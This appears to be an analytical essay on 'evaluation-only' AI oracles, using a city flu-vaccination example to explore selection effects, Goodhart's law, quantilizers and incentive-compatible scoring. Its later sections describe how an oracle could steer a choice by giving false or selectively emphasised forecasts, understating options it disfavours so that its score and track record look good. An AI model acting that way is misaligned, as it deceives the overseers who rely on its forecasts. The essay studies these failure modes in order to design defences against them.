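# Oracle AI that forecasts the results of options people write and proposes none of its own

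## The design and the reasons given for it

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It can't send emails or move money, so it affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Oracles are often discussed as systems that people could ask anything, including what they should do. In the narrower evaluation-only design, people write down the actions they are considering, and the oracle only forecasts what each would lead to.

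Suppose a city wants more of its adults to get a flu shot. Last winter 41% of them did. The health department has five written proposals, and it asks the oracle what share of adults would get the shot by the end of January under each. The table shows the answers (all the figures are invented).

| Proposal | Forecast share vaccinated |
|---|---|
| Two text-message reminders in October | 44% |
| Weekend clinics in pharmacies | 45% |
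| A $20 grocery voucher for each person vaccinated | 48% |
| A letter from the resident's own doctor | 43% |
| Nurses visiting large workplaces | 46% |

Each proposal is an option, meaning one candidate action described well enough for someone to forecast its results. "Do more outreach" would not qualify, because a forecaster would have to guess what it meant. The five proposals together are the option list, and option generation is the work of thinking them up, which the department did before it asked the oracle anything. Each percentage is a conditional forecast, an estimate of an outcome if the city carries out that option. The city also needs a decision rule to choose an option based on the percentages. It would choose the voucher if the rule were to take the highest number, but might well choose the text messages, which cost almost nothing, if the rule were to take the most extra vaccinations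 per dollar.

The usual way to encourage an oracle to report its real estimates is to grade its forecasts with a proper scoring rule. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines this as a score S(F, o), for a quantity F and a forecast o, that has its highest expected value when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign in front. Suppose the oracle estimates a 70% chance that the voucher lifts coverage above 45%, and let F be 1 if that happens and 0 if it does not. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 lowers it to −0.25.

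The guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect what happens, a condition that is hard to meet when the forecast is meant to guide a choice. Scoring also requires an observed outcome. If the city hands out vouchers, nobody learns what the workplace nurses would have achieved. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem in medicine. Asking their proposed oracle whether a treatment will work yields useful information only if someone tests the treatment on the occasions when the oracle is scored.

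### Oracles and "tool AI"

The *Oracle AI* entry in the encyclopedia on LessWrong, a discussion forum, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), an early detailed treatment, reviewed the ways people might control such a system. Some were physical, such as confining the machine, and others concerned the people communicating with it, whom a clever oracle might persuade. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that can act freely, but could still be dangerous.

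In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the research group now called MIRI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his complaints was that writers on oracles kept picturing an agent "trapped in a box", with aims of its own that its keepers had to hold in check. His own model was Google Maps, which scores some routes, shows the best one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He called such software a tool, as distinct from an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out.

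He had worked much of this out a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a supporter of the institute. The two published the exchange as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. It contains two little programs, and the shorter one came first. On 13 May 2011 Karnofsky wrote two lines of code: give a prediction function the data and one hypothetical action, then print the prediction. That is more or less the evaluation-only design. Five days later it had grown into something more ambitious, which in plain words runs like this:

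```
score = build_score(what the user asked for)
for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value   = score(outcome)
    if value beats the best so far: keep this action as best
report(best action)
```

The program first turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. It then goes through every possible action, forecasts and scores the result, and keeps the action with the best score. It reports that action, broken into parts, with forecasts for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to do something that people and computers could not do at the time. He asked Tallinn which function he would worry about. Tallinn chose the prediction function, and later called it "a rug" with all the potential problems underneath.

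In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, criticized a different part of the argument, pointing out that Google Maps does not check all possible routes and that nothing could check all possible actions. Real route-finders use a search method such as A*, which estimates the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Faster variants of A* guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best, so the route they return depends on the details of the algorithm, even if the program calculates the exact length of every route it examines.

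Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. Evaluating a solution is easy because anyone can count its moves. Finding short solutions is much harder. By his account, it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and about fifteen more to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. For open-ended problems, he concluded, the plan a machine returns will depend on both the goal and the kinds of plans its search method can easily generate. Describing the search as a loop over "all possible actions" hides the method's influence.

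I think this is the most useful point in the exchange for judging the evaluation-only design, because it describes a source of influence that doesn't depend on bad forecasts.

 

### What the evaluation-only design removes

Cut back to people's own proposals, the program shrinks to this:

```
for each option in option_list:
    outcome = predict(option, data)
    report(option, outcome)
```

This design drops the step that builds a score from the user's wishes and the comparison that keeps track of the highest-scoring action, because the city judges the outcomes with its own decision rule. It considers a list of five options instead of all possible actions. The prediction function is unchanged, so Tallinn's worry about it still applies in full. The report now covers every option without singling any out.

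Yudkowsky counted four components in Karnofsky's program that nobody had explained how to build: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that picks actions without trying them all, and a way of explaining the result to a person. Of these, the evaluation-only design needs only the world model and the way of explaining results.

The design also differs from Karnofsky's in where it divides the process. He separated working out the best action from carrying it out, while this design makes an earlier separation, between coming up with actions and forecasting their results. Success with one separation does not guarantee success with the other.

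The city's case shows how similar designs differ. If the department asks how to raise vaccination and gets back a scheme that none of its staff wrote, it is using an oracle that returns a plan, as Karnofsky's longer program does. If the system sends the text messages itself, it is an AI that acts. In Bostrom's classification, as Tallinn relayed it to Karnofsky, such a system is either a genie, which fulfils wishes, or a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without acting, is closer to the forecasting oracle.

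Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is even closer to this design. It may answer only from a fixed list that people have approved. In one of their examples, the list contains research projects, and the oracle names the one most likely to succeed. The funder then pays for that project and another drawn at random, and grades the oracle on how much better its pick did. The city's oracle differs in that it returns five forecasts and leaves the choice to the department.

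### The claimed gains

Much of the design's appeal is that people write the plans. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on Karnofsky's distinction, describes asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one that cures all diseases and one that kills everybody. Any reader would see the problem with the second, but readers could overlook a harmful detail in a less obvious plan, and a powerful search for high scores could find many such plans. People write bad proposals too, but no machine has searched millions of variants of the grocery voucher for the wording that scores best.

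People also understand the options they write. Yudkowsky's reply describes a possible alternative, in which a planning oracle gives a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no human can verify even that the protein will fold as described. The health department, by contrast, knows what a letter from a doctor is, what it costs and whom it might annoy. But if the oracle's model of the city is beyond human understanding, the department still has to take the forecast of 43% on trust, even though it understands the option.

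Another reason for the design is that its answers are short. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit their oracle to short messages because these leave little room for manipulation, and their illustration supposes that five bits is the most anyone can be sure is safe. Naming one of five proposals takes about 2.3 bits. Five forecasts in whole percentages can carry about 33 bits, which is well over that illustrative limit but far less than a page of advice. Numbers are also easier to check, since in February the city can count its vaccinations and compare the total with the 48% forecast, at least for the option it carried out.

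### The doubts

The most obvious drawback is that people may miss a good option. Suppose the best thing the city could do is to book every adult an appointment in advance and let people cancel. If nobody in the department thinks of this, nobody asks the oracle about it, though it might have forecast 55%. Yudkowsky's point about search applies to people too, since a department also lists the options it finds easy to invent, such as last year's programme or whatever a neighbouring city tried. How much is lost depends on how good people's lists are and how much better the missing options would have been.

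Leakage is the worry that generating and judging options will not stay separate. Tallinn raised it with Karnofsky early on, arguing that a good predictor becomes a powerful optimiser if someone attaches a trivial "master" program that keeps submitting candidate actions and keeps the best. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor to find which data packets, sent to the internet, would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Asked whether such an extension would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely"; he worried more about greedy or malicious users than about accidents. In the city, it could happen innocently if an analyst got tired of typing in proposals and wrote a script to try ten thousand versions of the voucher. The script would then, in effect, be writing the winning option.

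Tallinn expected rival groups to cut the time their systems spend waiting for the next human input, and in the evaluation-only design the system has to wait while people write options. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, which later looked back at the debate, reports a related reply from the essayist Gwern that AIs limited to supporting humans will be less intelligent and less efficient.

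Finally, the oracle might steer the choice without proposing anything. It could misreport, giving a forecast that differs from its actual estimate. For example, if it lowered the forecast for the nurses from 46% to 42%, the voucher would look safer than it is. It could also report selectively, giving only true forecasts but steering the choice through which outcomes it mentions or stresses.

Yudkowsky raised something close to this second possibility in the comments under his reply. Karnofsky had suggested a fixed procedure for answering questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" Yudkowsky answered that people who ask this want to know about the effects they care about, and that every action has far too many consequences to list. A plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music, and a system that lacked the information that music matters to people might not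 mention it. The city's table has the same gap, since it gives vaccination rates but not whether residents paid this year will expect payment next year, or whether the visiting nurses will leave a clinic short of staff. An oracle that mentions the clinic's staffing but not the expectation of payment pushes the city towards the voucher, even if none of its forecasts are false.

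## Theory: what can be gained by choosing from a list people wrote

A simple statistical model gives a rough idea of how much a short list costs.

Suppose the true results of possible options follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s. The oracle's forecasts correlate with the true results at r, so r = 1 means perfect forecasts and r = 0 means useless ones. People write N options and take the one with the best forecast. On average, that option beats the average option by

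```
gain = r × s × m(N)
```

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula holds because the highest of N forecasts is, on average, m(N) standard deviations above the mean forecast, but an option whose forecast is one standard deviation above the mean has a true result that averages only r standard deviations above the mean. Part of the option's lead is forecasting error.

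There is no simple formula for m(N), but Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 ln N), so m(N) grows slowly, and each further gain of the same size takes many more options than the one before.

In the vaccination example, suppose the average proposal would get 45% of adults vaccinated and s is 3 percentage points. Take r to be 0.7, which is about what Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured for the best AI model they tested. The expected coverage is then:

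| Options on the list | m(N) | Coverage with r = 0.7 | Coverage with a perfect oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 48.2% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 51.8% | 54.7% |

With five options, the imperfect oracle gains 0.81 s, or 2.4 points, and a perfect one gains 1.16 s, or 3.5 points. With 1,000 options, the imperfect oracle gains 2.27 s, or 6.8 points, so lengthening the list can add far more than improving the oracle. With just 13 options, the imperfect oracle matches a perfect one that has only five. Even if the oracle were much worse at judging the long list, with r as low as 0.25, choosing from the 1,000 options would still gain about as much as choosing from the original five.

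All this assumes that the options on both lists are equally good on average. People who know the city might write better proposals than a program that generates many candidates. If the average of the five human options rises by one s, to 48%, choosing the one with the best forecast gives 50.4% coverage on average. The gap to the result from the 1,000 generated options shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.4. The department would need about 127 options of the old quality to get the same result. To close the gap, its five options would have to be 1.46 s better on average.

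Whether people have such a lead depends on who or what writes the competing options. They probably do against a script that shuffles wordings. But Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found the reverse when they compared 200 product ideas from business students with 200 from GPT-4, a model from 2023. Possible customers put their chance of buying the students' products at 40% on average, against 46% to 49% for GPT-4's. Only five of the 40 best-rated ideas came from students. This result may not carry over from products for college students to public health programmes, because a department's staff have local knowledge that the students' task didn't require. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the human list starts ahead.

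### What the formula leaves out

Booking every adult an appointment, the option that nobody in the department thought of, would bring coverage to 55%, which is 3.3 standard deviations above the average. In the model, an option this good turns up by luck about once in 2,300 proposals, but the chance of finding it probably depends on who is proposing. Staff who think of vaccination in terms of reminders and incentives could write 2,300 proposals without reaching the appointment, while someone who had run a dental practice might suggest it in the first minute. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) describes the possible ideas as a landscape in which height stands for value, and argues that finding the highest point takes very different starting points. If the best option is in a part of the landscape that the department never searches, the formula understates the loss, and asking the same people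 for more ideas will do little to reduce it.

The formula also treats the options as independent, although proposals from one office tend to resemble each other. If every pair of options has correlation c, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − c), provided that r still describes how well the oracle ranks the options on the list. For example, an analyst might write 10,000 versions of one randomly chosen proposal, with c = 0.9. The expected maximum of 10,000 independent draws is about 3.85, but the similarity reduces this to 1.22. Choosing among the 10,000 versions would therefore gain about 0.85 s, hardly more than choosing among five unrelated proposals.

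People have written such lists for the flu-shot problem. *A guide to megastudies* describes how researchers invited about 100 behavioural scientists to submit designs in 2020, received more than 30, merged similar ones, and tested 22 messages on nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients. Twenty-two independent options would give an m(N) of 1.91. But all 22 were text messages, so even a forecaster that ranked them perfectly could not have selected vouchers or nurses.

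The options people write can become more alike as they learn more about a problem. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) models AI systems whose research proposals each depend partly on a shared signal and partly on random variation. More information about the task strengthens the shared signal and makes the proposals more alike. If the best ideas are those the signal makes least likely to be proposed, the best of a fixed number of proposals gets worse on average. Something similar could happen to the options written in a department where everyone has read the same briefing.

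A longer list may also contain worse options. Suppose the city replaces its five proposals with 1,000 that are 1.5 s worse on average, because the department accepted every submission. Choosing the one with the best forecast then gives about 47.3% coverage, slightly less than choosing from the original five. Adding the weak proposals to the five, instead of replacing them, should do no harm if the oracle reports what it actually expects from each proposal, taking into account that the new ones come from a poor batch. Adding them does harm when the oracle overrates some of them.

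### Bits of selection

A search for the best forecast finds good options, but it also finds options that the oracle forecasts too favourably. A longer list contains more of both, so the safety case for a short list is that it contains fewer of these overrated options.

Selection pressure can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of possibilities. Choosing one of N options applies at most log₂ N bits, which is 2.3 bits for five options, 10 for 1,000 and 13.3 for 10,000. If a share p of the options people write have a certain flaw, the chosen option has that flaw with a probability of at most N × p, however strongly the forecasts favour it, because a flawed option must be on the list before anyone can choose it. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would do serious harm that the oracle misses. With five proposals, the chance of choosing a harmful one is at most 0.5%. With 1,000, there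 is a 63% chance that the list contains at least one, and if the flaw also raises the forecast, the city will probably choose it.

The limit is a worst case. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much the selection changes the probability of each result. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n for the best of n samples. Converted to bits, the bound is about 1.2 for five options and 8.5 for 1,000.

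Neither figure includes the selection people apply when they write the list or revise it after seeing the forecasts. If the department writes five new proposals based on the winner and asks again, it can add up to 2.3 bits each time. Ten rounds allow as much selection as one choice from nearly ten million options. The limit also doesn't apply to any search that the chosen option starts. For example, if one of the five options is to let an advertising platform adjust the messages every day to get the most clicks, the city can choose it with 2.3 bits, but the platform's search for better messages has no such limit.

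### The optimizer's curse

Even when every forecast is right on average, the option with the best forecast tends to turn out worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that much. With 30 such options, the expected shortfall would be about 2.

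The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because the winner is then more often chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, replaced figures that were too small because of a simulation error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

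In the city's case, suppose each forecast equals the true result plus an independent error, again with r = 0.7 and s = 3 points. With five options of the original quality, the winning forecast averages 50.0%, but the result averages 47.4%. With 1,000 options, the winning forecast averages 58.9% and the result 51.8%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a general formula for this overstatement, which in the notation used here is (1 − r²) × σ × m(N), where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts. The longer list still gives a better result in this example, but its winning forecast overstates the result by much more, which matters if the city uses the 58.9% to decide how much money to spend.

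Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with what one would expect of such an option before seeing the estimate. In the normal model, this shrinks every forecast so that only a fraction r² of its distance from the average remains. With r = 0.7, 49% of that distance would remain, so a forecast of 58.9% would become 51.8%, which is what the city can expect to get.

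If all the forecasts are equally reliable, the correction leaves their order unchanged. Otherwise it can change the choice, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Suppose the forecasts are 48% for the grocery voucher and 46% for the workplace nurses, and the average is 45%. If dozens of cities have sent nurses to workplaces, the department might keep 90% of the nurses' lead over the average, which gives 45.9%. If nobody has tried the voucher, it might keep only 25% of the voucher's lead, which gives 45.75% and puts the nurses slightly ahead. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that always taking the highest estimate can be worse than the best rule by an unlimited factor, even if every estimate is unbiased. Its alternative subtracts an amount from each estimate that depends on how noisy that estimate is.

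A good oracle should make the correction itself, because a good estimate already accounts for how similar programmes usually turn out. Forecasts of 48% from such an oracle would be right on average, even for winning options, so the department should not shrink them a second time.

But what the oracle treats as usual has to be right for the options on the list. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where it is not. A treatment can take any strength from 0 to 1, and the past data sample the whole range at random. The fitted model is calibrated and accurate on average across that range, but it has the wrong form. It rates the maximum strength as best, when the maximum strength actually achieves nothing. The model's average accuracy does not help, because the decision maker chooses the point where the model is most wrong. People's proposals will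 often stay closer to the middle of past experience than a search for the highest forecast would, though a department could still propose something extreme, such as a $500 voucher.

### When errors have heavy tails

So far, a longer list has always given a better result on average if the options were equally good. This assumes the errors follow a normal distribution, in which huge errors almost never occur. Heavy-tailed errors are also mostly small, but occasionally one is enormous.

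As a crude example, suppose one proposal in 500 contains some detail that leads the oracle to forecast 70% coverage when the true result would be 40%. The city chooses such a proposal whenever one is on the list. The other numbers are unchanged.

| Options on the list | Coverage with ordinary errors only | Coverage with one freak forecast in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 48.2% | 48.1% |
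| 50 | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 48.4% |
| 1,000 | 51.8% | 41.6% |

With 1,000 options, the city now does worse than if it had picked a proposal at random. The best length is around 50, so five is too short. If the freak forecasts were a hundred times rarer, 1,000 options would again beat all the shorter lists in the table. The case for a short list therefore depends on how often the oracle makes such errors and how bad the results are. Here the bad result is mild, a failed campaign that reaches 40%. If the freak option injured people, the best list would be shorter.

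Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, demanding an ever higher forecast eventually gives options that are no better than average. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the true value of the selected options keeps rising without limit. Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are programs that score AI-written text, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but scoring text is very different from forecasting the results of city programmes, and they thought that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value.

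The harm can begin well before any limit. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated picking the highest-scoring of N candidates for N up to 512. With normal errors, more candidates always helped. With the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error, the true value of the pick rose and then fell as N grew. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller, but the fall occurred at all six levels of correlation simulated. In some further simulations, where the size of the errors varied between candidates, the pick ended up worse than a random one.

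El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest a rough rule for errors that follow a power law, which are particularly heavy-tailed. Under this rule, it can be counterproductive to keep less than the top fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates. That fraction is about half at r = 0.9 and about 14% at r = 0.99. Choosing one option from five would require an r of about 0.98. At r = 0.7 the expression is greater than 1, so any selection at all could be counterproductive. If the oracle's errors were this heavy-tailed, limiting the list to five options would not make it safe to trust the top forecast.

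They also describe a worse case, in which the size of the rare errors depends on the true value. If the largest overestimates occur for the most harmful options, hard selection can make the expected result arbitrarily bad, even though the errors average zero at every true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise finds that the outcome depends on how error and true value are related, as well as on the tails. An oracle that knew little about a rare drug reaction might make errors of this kind, because its forecast would leave out more harm when a proposal exposed more people to the drug.

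### Quantilizers

A designer can also limit selection without shortening the list. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

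A q-quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Taylor shows that its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of acting at random from that distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The factor is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

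Choosing the proposal with the best forecast from a list of five works much like a 0.2-quantilizer whose trusted distribution is what people write. Both methods make a harmful action at most five times as likely as it is in that distribution. In the normal model with r = 0.7, the quantilizer gains 0.98 s and the best of five gains 0.81 s. The quantilizer gains more because it always picks from the top fifth of everything people might write, while a list of five sometimes contains nothing from that fifth.

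To get the extra gain, the city would need a large pool of ordinary proposals. Suppose it had 1,000 and picked at random from the 200 with the best forecasts. Even with one freak forecast in 500, it would reach about 47.9% coverage, instead of the 41.6% it gets by taking the top forecast. But a department is unlikely to write 1,000 proposals. If an AI system writes them in the staff's style, the design is no longer evaluation-only, and the city has to trust the imitation.

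*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. People's own proposals are an obvious source, but the guarantee is only relative to what they write. If a tenth of a department's ideas are harmful, a limit of five times that rate means the choice could still be harmful half the time. MIRI's summary adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results. A city that chooses a vaccination campaign every winter faces a repeated decision, and small risks from each choice add up.

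Limiting selection also gives up some potential benefit in every decision, including those where the forecasts are fine. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects general limits on how hard an AI system optimizes because the expected loss of performance is significant and, in its assessment, outweighs the benefit. In the vaccination example, using a list of five options instead of 1,000 lowers coverage by 4.4 points when errors are normal, but raises it by 5.8 points when one forecast in 500 is a freak.

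## Theory: how an oracle could steer the choice without proposing anything

So far, the oracle has reported its actual estimates, even when they were wrong. It could instead give forecasts that push the city towards one of the proposals people wrote, and the usual way of grading forecasts can reward this.

Forecasts can change what they predict, an effect researchers call performative prediction. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would come true, so rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

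Sometimes the most accurate forecast is also the most harmful. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% would trigger the care and turn out far too high. The forecast with the smallest error is exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the care, so nine in ten of these patients die.

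Conditional forecasts can avoid this problem. The hospital asks for the risk with extra care and the risk without it, and neither figure depends on what the hospital then decides. The evaluation-only design uses the same kind of question for every option. But this works only if the options are specific. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. If they are told they won't enjoy one, they order something cheap there and don't enjoy it. Similarly, "Weekend clinics in pharmacies" doesn't specify the number of nurses, so a forecast of 45% may influence how many the department books.

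### Forecasts that nobody can check

The hospital can test only the forecast for the option it chooses. Suppose the risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, but the oracle reports 90% and 95%. The hospital withholds the care, so it never learns that the 95% was false. Under squared-error scoring, the oracle's expected score is −0.09. If it had reported both risks honestly, the hospital would have given the extra care and the expected score would have been lower, at −0.16, because deaths are harder to predict at a 20% risk than at a 90% risk.

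The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. In their example, which Hudson retells, option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25. The decision maker picks the option with the better forecast and grades the oracle with the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option chosen | Expected score |
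|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | −0.693 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (honest) | B | −0.562 |

The false forecast scores higher because even a proper scoring rule gives higher average scores for events that are easier to predict. B fails three times out of four, so it is easier to predict than a coin toss.

In the city, suppose results usually land within about 1 percentage point of the forecast for the doctor's letter, and within about 4 points for the grocery voucher. If the oracle reports honestly, the city chooses the voucher and the expected score is about −16. If it instead reported every other proposal at just under the letter's 43%, the city would choose the letter and the expected score would be about −1. Overselling the letter at 49% would also get it chosen, but the expected score would be about −37. So an oracle that maximised its score would understate the options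 it steered away from and forecast the chosen one accurately, which would make its track record look excellent.

Othman and Sandholm studied a single oracle advising a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast and sees only that option's result. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike whichever ones the decision maker wants, can both get the best option chosen every time and make honesty about that option the oracle's best policy. The result applies to an oracle that knows how its forecasts affect the choice and picks them to maximise its expected score.

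The evaluation-only design limits the damage because even an oracle with complete control over the choice can only pick from the list, while an oracle that wrote its own plans would have no such limit. The most the evaluation-only oracle could lower vaccination rates is 5 points, by getting the letter chosen instead of the voucher. A short list is also less likely to contain a seriously harmful option, which limits the chance of a seriously harmful choice even if the oracle would pick such an option whenever it could.

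### Choosing at random

One remedy is to choose partly at random instead of always taking the option with the best forecast. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the oracle's score for the chosen option's forecast by the chance that option had. If an option has chance d and its forecast would ordinarily score s, the option adds d × (s/d) = s to the oracle's expected score. Because d cancels out, the oracle gains nothing by changing it.

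In the example with options A and B, an honest forecast now has an expected score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Understating A at 0.2 lowers the score to −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479, whichever option looks better. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if the assistant might pick any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked.

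Every option needs some chance of being chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove this in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* for markets in which many experts forecast in turn. If an option can never be chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any report, so no scoring rule can make both of them prefer to report what they believe. With a single expert there are exceptions, but they are rare. A quantilizer would therefore not be enough, because an oracle could keep an option out of the top fraction with a false forecast that nobody would ever test.

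The drawback is that the city will sometimes carry out an option it thinks is worse. If the city gave the voucher a 96% chance and each of the other four proposals 1%, it would lose only 0.14 points of coverage on average. But about once in 25 winters it would pick something other than the voucher, and then it would have to multiply the oracle's score by 100. The largest possible multiplied score grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. Hudson notes that training an AI system this way would take more and more data as the chances shrink.

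Hudson also doubts that people could commit to carrying out a terrible option if a random draw picked it. If the oracle predicts that they will back out, it again has a reason to misreport. This is less of a problem when people write the list, because they can remove any option they would refuse to carry out before asking for forecasts.

A related method is to hide the forecasts on some randomly chosen occasions and grade the oracle only on those. Rubi and Johannes discuss this as a way to train a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If the city hid the forecasts one winter in ten and chose without them, a false forecast couldn't influence the choice in the graded winters. But forecasts for options that the staff would never choose unaided would still go untested, and a hidden answer could leak if someone asked the same question in other words.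 Rubi and Johannes also describe a problem with multiple oracles, in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer but takes account of the other's, so together they can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

### Paying for results

The decision maker can instead give up the symmetric score and reward the oracle for good results. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, an expert recommends an option, and the decision maker then offers the expert shares in the project at a price that rises with each share. The expert buys until the next share costs more than the expert thinks it is worth, so the number of shares bought shows how well the expert expects the project to go. Owning shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the best option.

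If the city cared only about coverage, a simple score of this kind would be

```
score = m × y − m²/2
```

where m is the forecast for the recommended option and y is the result, both in percentage points. An honest oracle that recommends the voucher expects 48²/2 = 1,152. Recommending the letter would bring only 43²/2 = 924.5. The same formula can be written as y²/2 − (y − m)²/2, which is a penalty for squared error plus a bonus for high coverage. On average the bonus for an unpredictable option is larger by exactly as much as the penalty, so predictability no longer matters.

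Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a score of this kind can strictly reward an expert for honestly reporting the best option and its expected utility, but not any other feature of its results. Suppose the best option could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad option leads to one bad outcome for certain. If the expert also earned a standard quadratic score for predicting the outcome, an honest forecast would earn 1 for the bad option and only 0.1 for the best one, which would give the expert a reason to recommend the bad option. The city therefore couldn't use the method to get honest, separate forecasts of cost and clinic staffing.

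It would also have to combine everything it cares about into one number, which brings back the scoring of people's wishes that the evaluation-only design removed from Karnofsky's program. Hudson adds that paying for results can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or can report. An oracle that earns more when coverage is higher also has an incentive to influence how the city counts vaccinations.

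### Scoring oracles against each other

Chen and colleagues show that grading the oracle on how much it improves on a reference forecast can also reward it for steering the choice with a false forecast. In their example, a company thinks solar power has a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind power a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but puts solar at 1/3. If the expert is honest, the company builds wind, and the expert earns nothing because they already agreed about wind. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar and pays the expert 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

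Hudson's solution is to use a reference forecast that is equally good for every option, which means one from another oracle with the same knowledge. With n oracles, oracle i's score is

```
S_i = s(p_i, o) − [sum of s(p_j, o) over the other oracles] / (n − 1)
```

Here p_i is oracle i's forecast for the chosen option, o is what happened, and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule such as the log score. With two oracles, each gets its own score minus the other's, so their totals add up to zero. An easily predicted option raises both ordinary scores equally, so it helps neither oracle.

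The decision maker also needs a rule for when forecasts disagree. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes an "optimistic" rule, under which the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best.

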